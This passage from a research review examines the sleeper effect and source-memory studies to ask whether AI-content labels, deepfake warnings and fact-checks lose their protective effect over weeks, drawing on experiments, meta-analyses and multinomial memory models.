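| Four-day week, irritating phrases and a disclaimer that did not restate the conclusion | 0.07 | +0.44 |
| Four-day week, disclaimer that restated the conclusion | 0.15 | +0.23 |
| Traffic rule, disclaimer | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Four-day week, irritating phrases only | 0.34 | +0.17 |
| Four-day week, disclaimer that did not restate the conclusion | 0.40 | +0.05 |

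In the top three rows, the cue had wiped out the article's effect, and agreement later rose by about 0.4 standard deviations. These are the only statistically significant rises in the table. Where the article still had an effect of 0.33 or more despite the cue, agreement rose by 0.17 at most.

Some of this pattern may be a statistical artefact, because a group that happens to score low on one test will tend to score higher on the next, whatever its members remember. But that is unlikely to explain three rises of this size, all with the same article and in the groups where Gruder and colleagues' conditions predicted them.

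### Before or after the message

In these experiments the cue came after the article. Most earlier researchers, including Gillig and Greenwald, had presented the cue first. Pratkanis and colleagues ran 17 experiments to find out how much the order mattered.

In the first 16 experiments, 478 people sat at computers and each read a long series of short messages. Some messages praised invented brands and were attributed to either the manufacturer or the magazine *Consumer Reports*. Others argued for policies, such as free school textbooks. Participants answered questions about each message no more than 20 screens after reading it. All 16 experiments therefore tested immediate effects, even though the researchers plotted how opinions changed during the session.

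The 16 experiments contained 26 tests of whether a distrusted message gained force. Five were significant, and in four of those the cue came after the message. These results were hard to repeat. In the seventh experiment, agreement with praise for a brand rose over time when people learned two screens later that it came from the manufacturer, but a nearly exact copy found no such rise. Averaged over all the tests, the effect was 0.065 when the cue came after the message and −0.016 when it came before or with it. Both effects are tiny, though they are not quite comparable with the other figures here because Pratkanis and colleagues calculated them from the slope of opinion over time.

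The results improved somewhat when the researchers asked people to write down each message's best argument before learning its source, and then to rate how trustworthy that source was. Rating a source also made people warier of trusted sources, perhaps because the question reminded them that someone was trying to persuade them.

The seventeenth experiment was the only one with a delayed test. Pratkanis and colleagues gave 400 students Gruder and colleagues' materials and reached 294 of them by telephone six weeks later, under the pretext of a different survey. The cue was an editor's note saying that new research had shown the article's conclusion to be false. Agreement rose by 0.30 standard deviations among students who read the note after the article. With an article shortened to 300 words, the rise was 0.23, which could be chance. Students who read the note first showed no rise (−0.08).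 Only 8.4% of the students could still recall what the note said.

This is the most direct evidence on timing, because students were randomly assigned to read the note first or last. But it is not overwhelming, since each of these groups had only about 60 people and the margins of error overlap. It also doesn't show that an early cue protects people better. Students who read the note first trusted the source more than those who read it last, and the article moderately persuaded them straight away. Their agreement may have failed to rise later partly because the note had reduced it less to begin with.

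Researchers still rely on the idea that information about a source's credibility loses its effect over time if people get it after the message. *The continued influence effect and situation models* predicts that such information should affect an immediate judgment but not one made 45 minutes later.

### Seventy-two data sets

Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. The groups that received a discounting cue had a median of 27 people, so a typical experiment was probably too small to detect an effect of 0.20. Nearly nine in ten data sets came from university students, and about as many came from the United States. On average, the first delayed test took place 18 days after the message.

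| People received | Average change over time (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Message with a discounting cue | +0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| Message with a cue that encouraged trust | −0.21 | −0.27 to −0.15 |
| Message without a cue | −0.11 | −0.21 to −0.02 |
| No message | +0.08 | −0.02 to 0.20 |

Agreement with distrusted messages rose by 0.08 standard deviations, or 0.09 under some of Kumkale and Albarracín's assumptions, which is about two points on our 100-point scale. But people who had received no message moved just as far in the same direction, so on average this is a relative sleeper effect, not an absolute one. This doesn't prove that the absolute effect is zero, because the figure for people without a message comes from only 13 data sets with 425 people and is itself compatible with no change.

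The change in protection depends on both the rise of 0.08 and the loss of 0.11 among people who got a message without a cue. Together, these averages suggest that protection shrank by about 0.19 standard deviations, but this is only a rough guide because they come from partly different experiments.

The overall average also hides large differences between experiments. Kumkale and Albarracín found three things that went with a bigger rise:

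- **The cue had suppressed the message at first.** For every additional 0.10 standard deviations by which a message persuaded people despite the cue, the later change was about 0.05 lower.
- **The cue came after the message.** When it came first, the average change was close to zero, however much people knew or cared about the topic.
- **People were able and motivated to think about the message.** If the cue came last and people had read the message more than once, knew the topic well or had a personal stake in it, agreement rose by about 0.25.

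The 0.25 rise is significantly larger than the 0.08 rise among people who received no message, so Kumkale and Albarracín do find an absolute sleeper effect under these circumstances. Two other experiments fit their account. Mazursky and Schul gave people a car advertisement followed by a disclaimer. Agreement rose by 0.59 among those asked to imagine driving the car and write down their thoughts about the arguments, but not among those without these instructions. In an experiment by Priester and colleagues, agreement rose by 0.61 among people who generally enjoy thinking hard and fell slightly among those who don't, but these groups were so small that both changes could be due to chance.

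The 0.25 comes from less varied evidence than it seems to. Of the ten data sets that combined a late cue with a topic of personal importance, eight used the article about the four-day week. Kumkale and Albarracín's conclusions held when they left out most of Pratkanis and colleagues' experiments, but that analysis still included Gruder and colleagues' experiments. Pratkanis and colleagues suspected that the four-day-week article was unusually well suited to producing the effect, and that a wider range of topics might have produced only a weak one.

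The kind of cue also seems to matter. Agreement later rose by 0.22 when a disclaimer had told people the message was wrong, but by only 0.02 when the cue was a poor source. Disclaimers always came after the message, which may account for much of the difference. When the poor source was also given after the message, the rise was 0.09, still smaller than for disclaimers, though that difference could be due to chance. The length of the delay made no detectable difference.

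### Attention, and headlines that begin with "Shocking!"

Timing may matter mainly because it affects what people concentrate on. *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators* (Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento, 2017) tested this with advertisements for an invented student party. In one condition, the party had strong arguments, such as better pay for students in campus jobs, but unimpressive candidates, who were part-time students who hadn't chosen a subject. The 215 students in the first experiment were initially neutral about voting for the party.

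The researchers then asked some of the students detailed questions about the arguments and others about the candidates. About 45 minutes later, support had risen by 0.55 points on an 11-point scale among students who had focused on the arguments and fallen by 0.53 among those who had focused on the candidates. Which advertisement they had read first made no difference. In a second experiment, with 74 students, those who had studied the arguments more closely became 0.72 points more favourable, while those who had studied the candidates hardly changed.

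Students who had concentrated on the candidates also became more supportive of weak proposals, such as spending leftover fees on banquets, when impressive candidates had made them. So a bad argument can gain force if people remember the good source and forget how poor the argument was. The changes were modest, and 45 minutes is too short to test delayed effects, but Albarracín and colleagues report the same pattern in a third experiment that lasted two weeks.

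More recent evidence comes from news headlines. *The Immediate and Delayed Beliefs in Headlines With High-arousal Sentence Starters* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2025) studied openings such as "Shocking!", which readers associate with poor journalism. *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* (Petrova, 2025) describes the study's five experiments with Chinese participants. In the first, 503 people rated headlines about health, either plain ("Smoking may bring lower back pain") or with "Shocking!" in front. They believed the sensational versions less. When they rated the headlines again after 54 days, without the sensational words, they believed the formerly sensational ones more than they had at first.

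The researchers found the same pattern after two weeks, with other health headlines and with full articles. Belief in related claims that the headline had not mentioned also rose. Across the five experiments, the initial drop and the later recovery were both medium-sized, so the recovery was much larger than the average in Kumkale and Albarracín's meta-analysis.

Two of these results do not fit the older ones. First, belief rebounded even though the cue came before the message, where rebounds are supposed to be rare. This conflict may be smaller than it looks, since people take in a ten-word headline almost at once and can hardly form an opinion of the source before they reach the claim. Second, belief rose even among people whom the researchers reminded of the original headline, including the word "Shocking!" If Kelman and Hovland were right about reinstatement, the reminder should have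 brought the doubt back.

One possible reason is that "Shocking!" gives readers no lasting reason for doubt. Someone who remembers that *Pravda* wrote an article still has a reason to distrust it, but someone who remembers a lurid headline may no longer be bothered by it. Participants may also have come across the same health advice elsewhere in the meantime, since Zhou and colleagues used true claims to avoid misleading anyone. Without a group that never saw the headlines, we cannot tell how much belief would have risen anyway.

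### What the conditions imply for AI labels

The AI labels on written policy arguments and on the chatbot that argued for policies don't meet the second condition, because they did not detectably reduce persuasion. If people who saw those labels agreed more a month later, forgetting the label would be a poor explanation.

A later rise in influence is more likely with deepfake warnings, because they suppressed much of the videos' effect. But they did not suppress all of it, as Gruder and colleagues required, and the meta-analysis suggests a smaller rise than in their best examples.

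The video's remaining effect on unwarned viewers limits how far L can rise. In the experiment with the fictional official, L was 0.91 points at first. Suppose the unwarned video's effect fades from 2.43 points to 1.60 (an invented figure) after a month. Viewers who have completely forgotten the warning should then be affected as much as unwarned viewers, so L could rise from 0.91 to 1.60 at most. If the unwarned effect fades to 0.91 or less, no absolute sleeper effect is possible, because even completely forgetting the warning would not raise L above its starting value. The warning's protection could still disappear entirely in that case, so the absence of a rebound would not show that the warning still works.

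Labeling misleading images as AI-generated lowered belief by about 0.18 standard deviations. This leaves even less room for a rebound, which could hardly be larger than the initial drop. A rebound that small would go unnoticed with groups of 27 people, the median in the older literature.

The intent disclosure for chatbots halved persuasion, so it could in principle produce a rebound too. But people read it before the conversation, as they did with the deepfake warnings, and rebounds were rarer when the cue came first. Kumkale and Albarracín do list two data sets by Hannah and Sternthal with this order in which agreement still rose, by 0.82 and 1.13 standard deviations. Hannah and Sternthal had asked participants several questions about the message and the source shortly before measuring their opinions. A conversation also makes people think about the arguments, which favours a rebound if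 the disclosure fades.

Wording probably matters for the same reason it did at first. The label "AI generated" describes a source, and poor sources produced almost no rise on average. A notice that the content is false or that the person never said the words is closer to a disclaimer. The notices that protect people most on the first day could therefore also lose the most protection over time.

Many labels appear next to a post instead of before or after it, so readers may notice them at any point. Hovland and Weiss printed the author's name on the same page as the article and found small later rises in persuasion that could be due to chance. A label that readers overlook cannot reduce a post's influence, so the risk comes from labels that they notice, take seriously and then stop thinking about while they concentrate on the content.

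The closest match to Gruder and colleagues' experiments would be a label that people see only after watching the video. Someone might watch a convincing video of a politician, think it over because an election is coming up, and only then learn from a platform label or a friend that it was a deepfake. The correction might cancel the video's effect that evening, but based on the evidence from the four-day-week article, this is the case in which we should most expect the effect to return.

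## Why a label can fade before the message does

If a deepfake's effect does return weeks after a correction, the obvious explanation is that people have forgotten the correction. Psychologists have proposed this and two other explanations, which differ on how much a reminder would help. A platform could show a label again to people who have forgotten it, but a reminder may do little for people who remember the label and no longer care about it.

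### Forgetting, dissociation and differential decay

According to the forgetting account, which Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield proposed to explain the army film results, people forget where they learned something before they forget what they learned. If so, people who have come to agree more with a distrusted message should be unable to name its source, and reminding them of the source should bring back their doubts.

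Hovland and Weiss soon found evidence against the first of these predictions. Pratkanis and colleagues recount that most of the Yale students could still recall the sources later, including the distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss therefore switched to dissociation, the idea that the link in memory between the message and the cue weakens, although people may still recall both. A student who is asked who wrote the submarine article will answer *Pravda*, but when asked whether atomic submarines are feasible, the same student will think of the arguments without thinking of *Pravda*. If this is right, a reminder of the source should still work because it restores the link.

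Pratkanis and colleagues prefer a third account, differential decay, in which the cue's impact fades faster than the message's. They treat the message and the cue as two messages that push opinion in opposite directions. In 1959, Miller and Campbell gave people two opposing messages in close succession. The second message initially had more influence, but the first had more influence later. An editor's note that follows an article would similarly have a strong effect that soon wears off. People may still remember reading the note after it stops affecting their opinion.

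Suppose the message alone initially raises agreement by 12 points, and this effect halves every 30 days. Suppose also that the cue initially lowers agreement by 12 points, and its effect halves every 10 days. If the two effects simply add, L is U minus the reduction from the cue, so protection (U − L) equals that reduction.

| Day (all numbers invented) | Message alone (U) | Cue's effect (protection) | Message with cue (L) |
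|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 60 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 |

The discounted message becomes more persuasive for about three and a half weeks and then fades like any other message. A researcher who measured the effect after 60 days would find a smaller rise than one who measured it after 30, even though the label's protection would have almost disappeared by day 60.

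The effects of a message and a warning can fade at different rates only if people keep the two separate in memory. Pratkanis and colleagues think that people who read the warning first argue with the message as they read it, which weakens its effect and links the message to its source in memory. A warning that comes first should therefore rarely lead to a later rise in belief.

If differential decay is right, the effect of a reminder is less clear. Reminding people only that there was a note should change little, since they may have remembered it all along. Reading the note again might work, but it would act as a new message, and its effect would also fade.

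| Account | Can people name the source later? | Does a reminder restore doubt? | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | No | Yes | Most of Hovland and Weiss's students could |
| Dissociation | Often, if someone asks | Yes | Belief in "Shocking!" headlines rose despite a reminder; the order of message and cue seems to matter |
| Differential decay | Perhaps, but it makes no difference | Only if it persuades them afresh | Belief sometimes rose although the cue came first |

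None of this evidence is decisive. Pratkanis and colleagues argue that dissociation cannot explain why the order matters, since the link between message and cue should weaken regardless of which came first. But they concede that it could if a late cue were only loosely attached to the message, and their own account relies on a similar assumption. Their memory data also fit plain forgetting quite well. Six weeks later, half of the students who had read the article still mentioned the experiment as a place where they had recently come across the four-day week, but few could recall what was in the editor's note. This doesn't contradict Hovland and Weiss, because it is probably easier to remember that something came from *Pravda* than to recall the content of a note.

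Kumkale and Albarracín consider the three accounts very similar, because researchers cannot tell for certain whether a memory is gone or only hard to reach. Someone who fails to recall a label may still have it stored. In most tests of memory for sources, people see the item again without its source. In *A novel paradigm to assess storage of sources in memory*, Symeonidou and Kuhlmann (2021) instead showed the source again during the test, to make the stored memory easier to reach. Researchers could do the same with AI labels by showing people a post both with and without its label and asking which version they had seen.

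### How people work out where a memory came from

In all three accounts, people store the cue and then lose it or stop being moved by it. Since the 1990s, memory researchers have mostly used a different framework. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets it out to explain how people decide whether they saw, heard, read or imagined something. In an encyclopedia entry with the same title, Johnson and Mitchell explain that a memory typically has no tag or label that specifies its origin. People infer where a memory probably came from by what it is like.

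*Monitoring what is real* points out, for example, that someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that they heard it on the radio. People also infer the source from what they know about the world. In an example from *Source memory for advertisements*, someone decides that they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. Such inferences are usually right, because left-wing newspapers do tend to print left-wing statements, but they go wrong when a message comes from an unexpected source.

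A month later, the woman who read about pay for college athletes remembers the $178,000 figure, and nothing about it suggests that it came from an AI. She may vaguely remember reading the argument on her phone, in sober prose with statistics, and conclude that it came from a newspaper. She has then lost a reason to doubt the argument and also credits it to a source she trusts.

This also helps explain why people tend to remember a message longer than its source. People can recognise something they have read even when their memory of it is fairly incomplete, but they need a more complete memory to say where they read it, as Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024) note in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring*. Poor attention harms memory for the source more than memory for the item, according to *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory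 for source information*, and people also make more mistakes about the source when the possible sources resemble each other. Both problems seem likely to affect AI labels, because people often scroll past them and a text by a language model reads much like a text by a person.

Johnson and Mitchell add that people make more errors when they focused on their own emotions during an event instead of its details. This could weaken labels on upsetting videos, since a viewer focused on their anger may never connect the label with what they are watching. People check their memories more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences. For instance, they might ask whether the friend they remember seeing at a party was out of town that week. But for most everyday purposes they rely on a quick impression, and someone repeating a statistic at dinner will probably do the same.

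A flaw in the content may therefore be a better reminder than a notice beside it, because people remember the flaw as part of the content. Viewers who recognised Clark and Lewandowsky's first deepfake as fake cited such flaws more often than the warning. As AI-generated videos improve, viewers will have fewer such clues.

### When people remember the label and the message still works

In the explanations so far, a message regains its influence because the label stops working. But in continued influence, a message still partly influences people who know it is false. Clark and Lewandowsky found this minutes after people watched their deepfakes.

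Researchers have two main explanations, which can both be true. On the retrieval-failure account, people store both the claim and its retraction. The claim comes to mind automatically, but remembering the retraction takes effort and sometimes fails. On the model-updating account, people build a mental picture of what happened and never fully revise it. Removing a false cause leaves the story incomplete, which people dislike. A retraction works better if it supplies another cause, though even then the original claim often keeps some influence. A label on a deepfake usually doesn't supply an alternative, so viewers learn that the official never confessed in that bar but not what he did instead.

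*The continued influence effect and situation models* reports an experiment designed to separate the two explanations. The 435 participants read an invented news report about the closure of a waterworks. One source blamed a company for dumping toxic chemicals, and another later withdrew the accusation. Each source was either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Some participants learned which it was just before they read the source's statement, and others only afterwards.

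The source's credibility mattered only if participants knew about it before they read the statement. These participants held on to the accusation more strongly when a journalist had made it, and gave it up more readily when a journalist had withdrawn it. Other participants learned about the sources after reading, but well before the final questions, and the information made no difference. If the only problem were retrieving information at the moment of judgment, it should have helped. The researchers therefore favour the model-updating account, although it could not explain all their results.

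This suggests that a source label may have no effect, even on the first day, if people see it only after the content. That seems to conflict with Gruder and colleagues' experiments, in which a late disclaimer completely cancelled an article's effect. But their disclaimer rejected the article's conclusion, while a label such as "AI-generated" leaves readers to go back and work out how it should affect their opinion.

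Some kinds of content are also harder to put aside than others. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, asked 1,500 people to guess what share of analysts had rated an invented company positively. Any share was equally likely, so the best guess without further information was 50%. Participants then saw one analyst's verdict, either as a single sentence ("A randomly drawn analyst thinks the company is good") or with a paragraph in which the analyst praised or criticised, say, the company's leaders. After making a first guess, some participants learned that the analyst had been talking about a different company. Their best guess was then 50% again, and they could win a bonus for accuracy.

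Guesses remained 1.3 percentage points away from 50% in the direction of the verdict after a bare verdict, and 4.2 points away after a story. Both shifts are small, but participants had passed a test of whether they understood that irrelevant information should not count. The difference persisted when Musolff and colleagues told people the verdict was irrelevant before showing it to them. Guesses then stayed 3.5 points away after stories and 0.5 after bare verdicts, so even an early and entirely credible warning did not stop stories from influencing them.

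The stories were longer than the bare verdicts, but length alone doesn't seem to explain why their effect lasted. In a further experiment with 750 people, neutral stories left an effect of 1.7 points, not significantly more than the 0.8 left by bare verdicts. Musolff and colleagues think that a glowing or damning story makes people imagine a company and think of similar ones, and that this image remains after the facts behind it are discredited. When participants described a company aloud, their tone of voice followed the direction of a discredited story about twice as strongly as it followed a discredited verdict. Most of the remaining effect came from people who said the story had influenced them and who evidently couldn't correct for it, while about a third came from people who said it hadn't influenced them.

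Everything in these experiments happened within minutes, so they show how much of a story's influence remains after a correction but not how long it lasts. An irrelevant verdict about an invented company also differs greatly from a political deepfake. Still, the results make it more plausible that vivid content keeps some influence whether or not people remember the label.

### Repetition without the label

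People usually come across a claim more than once, and the label may be there only the first time. For example, someone might see a labelled video, then hear a colleague mention the story and read a post that repeats it. Psychologists have long known that people find a statement truer if they have encountered it before, a pattern called the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to take in, and people treat this ease as a sign of truth. They are often right to do so, because they have heard the statement from several reliable sources, but the feeling is the same when one unreliable source has repeated it.

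*The Trajectory of Truth* explains that the effect of repetition on belief could grow or shrink over time, depending on why repetition works. If people forget where they first encountered a statement and attribute its familiarity to a better source, the effect should grow, much like a sleeper effect. If the effect depends on how fresh and easy the statement feels, it should shrink. Researchers have far more evidence from the first day than from later weeks. Of roughly 360 results in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, 41 came from tests more than a week after exposure, and 40 involved a cue that the statement was false.

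AI makes repeated messages easier to produce and harder to spot. Political campaigns have long posted the same text from many accounts, which readers may recognise as a coordinated effort. A language model can word each copy differently. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) took repeated posts from two disinformation campaigns, one about the 2020 US election and one about COVID-19, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rephrase them. They showed 1,200 people the identical copies, the rephrased versions or unrelated posts.

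Overall, neither form of repetition significantly increased belief. The rephrased posts raised belief in the exact claim by 0.13 points on a six-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.29). Dash and colleagues suggest this is because most participants already rejected the claims, and repetition works best when people are unsure. The rephrased posts raised belief by 0.30 points more among Republicans, who believed the claims more to begin with, than among Democrats. This comparison was exploratory and only just reached significance, so it needs to be replicated before we rely on it.

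People who saw the rephrased posts thought that more of the public agreed with the campaigns' broader story. Identical copies had no significant effect on this, but the difference between rephrased and identical posts could be due to chance. The impression that many people agree could make labels less effective, because a label on one post gives no reason to doubt the dozens of others that seem to confirm it. This is a guess, since the experiment measured immediate effects and did not involve labels.

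### How to measure memory for a source

To find out whether people remember an AI label, a researcher might show them a message a month later and ask whether an AI wrote it. But people who don't remember will guess, and many guesses will be right. Psychologists account for this with a multinomial model, which breaks an answer into the steps that could have led to it and estimates the probability of each step.

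Take a message that an AI wrote. The person can reach the correct answer, "I saw this before and an AI wrote it", in three ways. They may recognise the message and remember its source, recognise it and guess the source, or not recognise it and guess everything. The probability of a correct answer is the sum of these:

P(correct) = Dd + D(1 − d)a + (1 − D)bg

- D is the probability of recognising the message.
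- d is the probability of remembering that an AI wrote it, for someone who recognises it.
- a is the probability of guessing "AI", for someone who recognises the message but doesn't remember the source.
- b is the probability of guessing "seen before", for someone who doesn't recognise the message.
- g is the probability of also guessing "AI", for someone who has just guessed "seen before".

Suppose people recognise an AI-labelled message 80% of the time (D = 0.8) and, when they do, remember its source 25% of the time (d = 0.25). If they recognise the message but don't remember the source, they guess AI half the time (a = 0.5). If they don't recognise the message, they guess that it is old 20% of the time (b = 0.2), and then guess AI half the time (g = 0.5). They give the fully correct answer 52% of the time, which includes 20% from memory, 30% from guessing the source of a message they recognised,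 and 2% from guessing both. They call the message old 84% of the time (0.80 + 0.04), and when they do, they name the right source 62% of the time (0.52 / 0.84). A researcher might therefore report that most people remembered the AI, although only 25% of those who recognised the message did.

Researchers can only see participants' answers, so they have to estimate D and d from those. To do this, they also need answers about messages written by humans and messages that participants have never seen. With the numbers above, participants would call 84% of old messages old, and also 4% of new ones if they are as good at rejecting new messages as at recognising old ones. The difference of 80 percentage points is D. They would answer "AI" for 52% of the AI messages and, if they remember both kinds of source equally well, for 32% of the human ones. This difference of 20 percentage points is D times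 d, so d is 0.20 / 0.80, or 25%.

Guessing matters more for AI labels than for most sources, because people's assumptions about how much text is written by AI are changing. Suppose people come to think that an AI wrote most of what they read online, so that a and g rise from 0.5 to 0.8. They would name the right source for 85% of the AI messages they call old, even though they remembered no more labels than before. People can also remember a label that wasn't there, as some of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants did. A researcher who asked only the people who saw a label would miss these false memories.

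### What people remember about AI authorship

Researchers have begun to use these methods on AI. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026), the study with the longest delay, tested whether people remember which parts of their own work they did with AI. The 184 participants came up with five ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. A chatbot helped with half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About six days later, participants saw their sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones, and had to say which parts they had done with AI.

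| Who produced what | Idea: correct source | Sentence: correct source |
|---|---|---|
| Own idea, own sentence | 92% | 92% |
| AI idea, own sentence | 38% | 79% |
| Own idea, AI sentence | 64% | 80% |
| AI idea, AI sentence | 79% | 89% |

When participants had written their own sentence about an AI's idea, they correctly identified the source of the idea only 38% of the time. Guessing would have given about 50%, so forgetting alone doesn't explain the result. Participants saw a sentence in their own style and apparently concluded that the idea was theirs too, as we would expect from the source-monitoring framework. More than half said they had used the writing style as a clue. Their confidence in this condition averaged 80 out of 100 and was no lower when they were wrong.

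Zindulka and colleagues also fitted a multinomial model to the answers. In the notation above, D was 0.86, so participants recognised most of their work, but d was only 0.39 for ideas and 0.62 for sentences. When participants didn't remember the source, they guessed "AI" 43% of the time for ideas and 60% of the time for sentences. For an AI idea that they recognised, the expected rate of correct answers is 65% (0.39 + 0.61 × 0.43), and two-fifths of those are lucky guesses. These figures are only averages, as the model did not fit perfectly, probably because the source was easier to guess for some texts than for others.

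It is hard to say whether people would remember a label on someone else's post better or worse than participants remembered what came from the chatbot. Participants had typed requests and pasted the answers, which should be more memorable than a line of small print. But they also had to separate their own thoughts from very similar suggestions, which readers of a labelled post don't have to do. Zindulka and colleagues note that people generally recognise material better if they produced it themselves, but can become worse at telling it apart from similar material by others.

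In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to ordinary reading. They asked 101 German speakers in a University of Mannheim online study to imagine preparing for a pub quiz. Participants read 84 trivia statements on simplified screenshots of six websites. Three of the sites had AI-written content, such as ChatGPT, and three had human-written content, such as Wikipedia. After a short unrelated task, participants took a surprise test on where each statement had appeared.

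The researchers looked at the mistakes people made when naming a statement's source. Someone who forgets that a statement came from ChatGPT but remembers that it came from an AI will pick another AI website, such as Gemini, rather than Wikipedia. If people mix up websites within a category more often than across categories, they must have remembered something about the category. The model again has to allow for guessing, because someone who remembers nothing may also pick Gemini.

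Participants recognised the statements well (D = 0.79), but the estimated probability of remembering that a statement came from an AI was zero (SE = 0.06), compared with 0.12 (SE = 0.05) for human-written websites. Given the standard error, the true probability for AI might have been as high as about 0.12. Even then, memory for the source was poor within the same session, so these readers had barely taken in the distinction and had little to forget later.

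Metzger and colleagues caution that participants hardly remembered the individual websites either, and may have paid no attention to sources at all. They had little reason to, since there were 84 pieces of trivia and they had no warning of a test. The websites also carried no explicit AI labels. The researchers plan a follow-up with more prominent sources.

An earlier experiment shows that people can remember labels very well, at least briefly. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024) showed 204 people about 51 short clips of then US president Joe Biden. A label below each clip read either "actual video" or "Deepfake". After some questionnaires, participants read the statements from the clips and had to recall the labels. They were right for 93.8% of the deepfakes and 84.2% of the real videos.

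Participants called 93.8% of the deepfakes and 15.8% of the real videos deepfakes. They mistook real videos for deepfakes more often than they missed deepfakes, which suggests that they tended to say "deepfake" when unsure. If we assume that they recognised every statement and remembered both labels equally well, the multinomial model estimates from the difference between the two percentages that they remembered the label for about 78% of the videos. For the other 22%, they would have guessed "deepfake" about seven times in ten.

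Even 78% probably overstates how well participants remembered the labels, because the statements contained clues. In one deepfake, Biden seemed to favour renaming the White House to something "more politically correct", which participants could doubt without remembering the label. Those who found the fake statements more believable recalled the labels less well. This is worrying for platforms because believable deepfakes are the most likely to mislead people. The clips also hardly changed how much participants liked Biden, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether remembering a label protects people from persuasion.

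Tenhundfeld and colleagues used explicit labels but tested memory in the same session, while Zindulka and colleagues waited a week but used no labels. Neither of these studies, nor the one by Metzger and colleagues, asked people weeks later whether they remembered an AI label on a message meant to persuade them. The closest evidence is still the editor's note about the four-day week, which participants largely forgot. Even a good memory test would not show whether the label still worked. If differential decay is right, people may remember a label that no longer affects their opinion, so researchers would have to measure belief and memory in the same people.

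## How long warnings on false news last, and what extends them

Researchers who study false news have measured belief and memory in the same people. They show someone a false headline with a veracity warning, then ask about it again without the warning a week, two weeks or a month later. These experiments are the closest well-studied comparison for AI labels, but unlike a "false" tag, an AI label doesn't indicate whether the content is true. Someone who remembers that an AI wrote the case for paying college athletes still has to decide whether the case is any good.

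Veracity warnings also tend to lower belief more on the first day than AI labels do. Studies of them can therefore suggest how protection fades when a label is effective at first, as the deepfake warnings were. They are of little use for understanding the labels on policy arguments, which gave no detectable protection in the first place.

### About half is left after a week

The largest set of delayed tests comes from the 2020 US election, when a team ran eight experiments on fact-checks with 17,629 people and surveyed them again later. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* reports that 48.9% of a fact-check's effect on belief remained after one week and 34.3% after more than two weeks, replacing the team's original figures of 66% and 50%. The plausible range for the 34.3% figure runs from slightly below zero to 76%, so the errata withdraw the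 claim that the effect is still detectable after two weeks. The original percentages came from an earlier version of the analysis, and the support for the two-week claim came from code that had mixed up the survey rounds.

Even the corrected average doesn't describe a typical fact-check. The team followed six corrections into the last round. The effect of one, about whether Donald Trump had said "Good" about children being separated from their parents, had barely faded. The team could not distinguish the effects of the other five from zero. So some corrections may last and most may not, rather than all of them losing two-thirds of their effect.

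Results from other delayed tests vary just as much. According to the summary in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom still made beliefs more accurate two weeks later, but fact-checks about COVID-19 in the United States, Great Britain and Canada lost their effect within weeks.

The effect of a fact-check corresponds to the protection a label gives, so the percentages in the errata measure how much protection was left. They don't show whether protection fell because corrected people drifted back towards the false claim or because uncorrected people stopped believing it.

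### Which group moved

In *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) compared participants who saw only false claims, only fact-checks of those claims, both, or neither. Those who saw neither gave the claims an average belief rating of 4.29.

| What people saw | Belief at the immediate test | Belief at the delayed test |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 3.88 | 5.06 |
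| Claim and fact-check | 1.92 | 3.82 |
| Fact-check only | 2.37 | 3.99 |

At first, the fact-check lowered belief in a claim that people had seen by 1.96 points (3.88 − 1.92). At the delayed test it lowered belief by 1.24 points (5.06 − 3.82), so 63% of the initial effect remained. The effect shrank because belief in the corrected claims rose more (1.90 points) than belief in the uncorrected claims (1.18 points).

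Belief doubled in the corrected group, but these people still believed the claims slightly less than people who had never seen them. This is therefore a fading boomerang, not an absolute sleeper effect. The fact-check had pushed belief below the baseline, as it is meant to do with a false claim, and that effect was fading. A researcher who had followed only the corrected group might have concluded that the fact-check had failed.

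Repeating a warning often means repeating the claim, but Ecker and his colleagues found no sign that this makes the claim more believable by making it more familiar. As the last row shows, people who had seen the claim only inside a fact-check believed it no more at the delayed test than people who had never seen it.

### Warnings before, with or after a headline

Sleeper-effect experiments suggested that people who are given a reason to doubt a message before they see it are less likely to come to believe it later. Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, tested whether that holds for warnings on political news. They showed 541 Americans 15 headlines with photographs, laid out like social media posts. Twelve were true, and Grady had invented the other three, including one claiming that the head of the Democratic Party's national committee had privately called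 electing Democrats "more important" than the letter of the law.

Everyone received a warning about the invented headlines, but at different times:

- **Before:** a box covered the headline and photograph until participants clicked to confirm that they had understood the warning.
- **During:** the warning appeared in a box directly under the headline.
- **After:** participants rated the headline, and only the next page told them that the story was "entirely made up and false".

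At the end of the session, Grady and her colleagues reminded everyone that the stories with warnings were made up. Two weeks later, 429 people returned and rated the same three headlines again, this time without warnings, along with true headlines.

The "after" group first rated the headlines before seeing any warning, so those ratings serve as a baseline. On a five-point scale, people warned beforehand rated false headlines 1.28 points below this baseline when the headlines suited their politics and 0.73 points below it when they didn't. The early warning was not significantly better than the one under the headline.

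Both warnings also reduced partisan bias at first. People who saw no warning believed a false headline 0.63 points more if it favored their own side. This gap was 0.22 points with a warning under the headline and 0.08 with a warning beforehand, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

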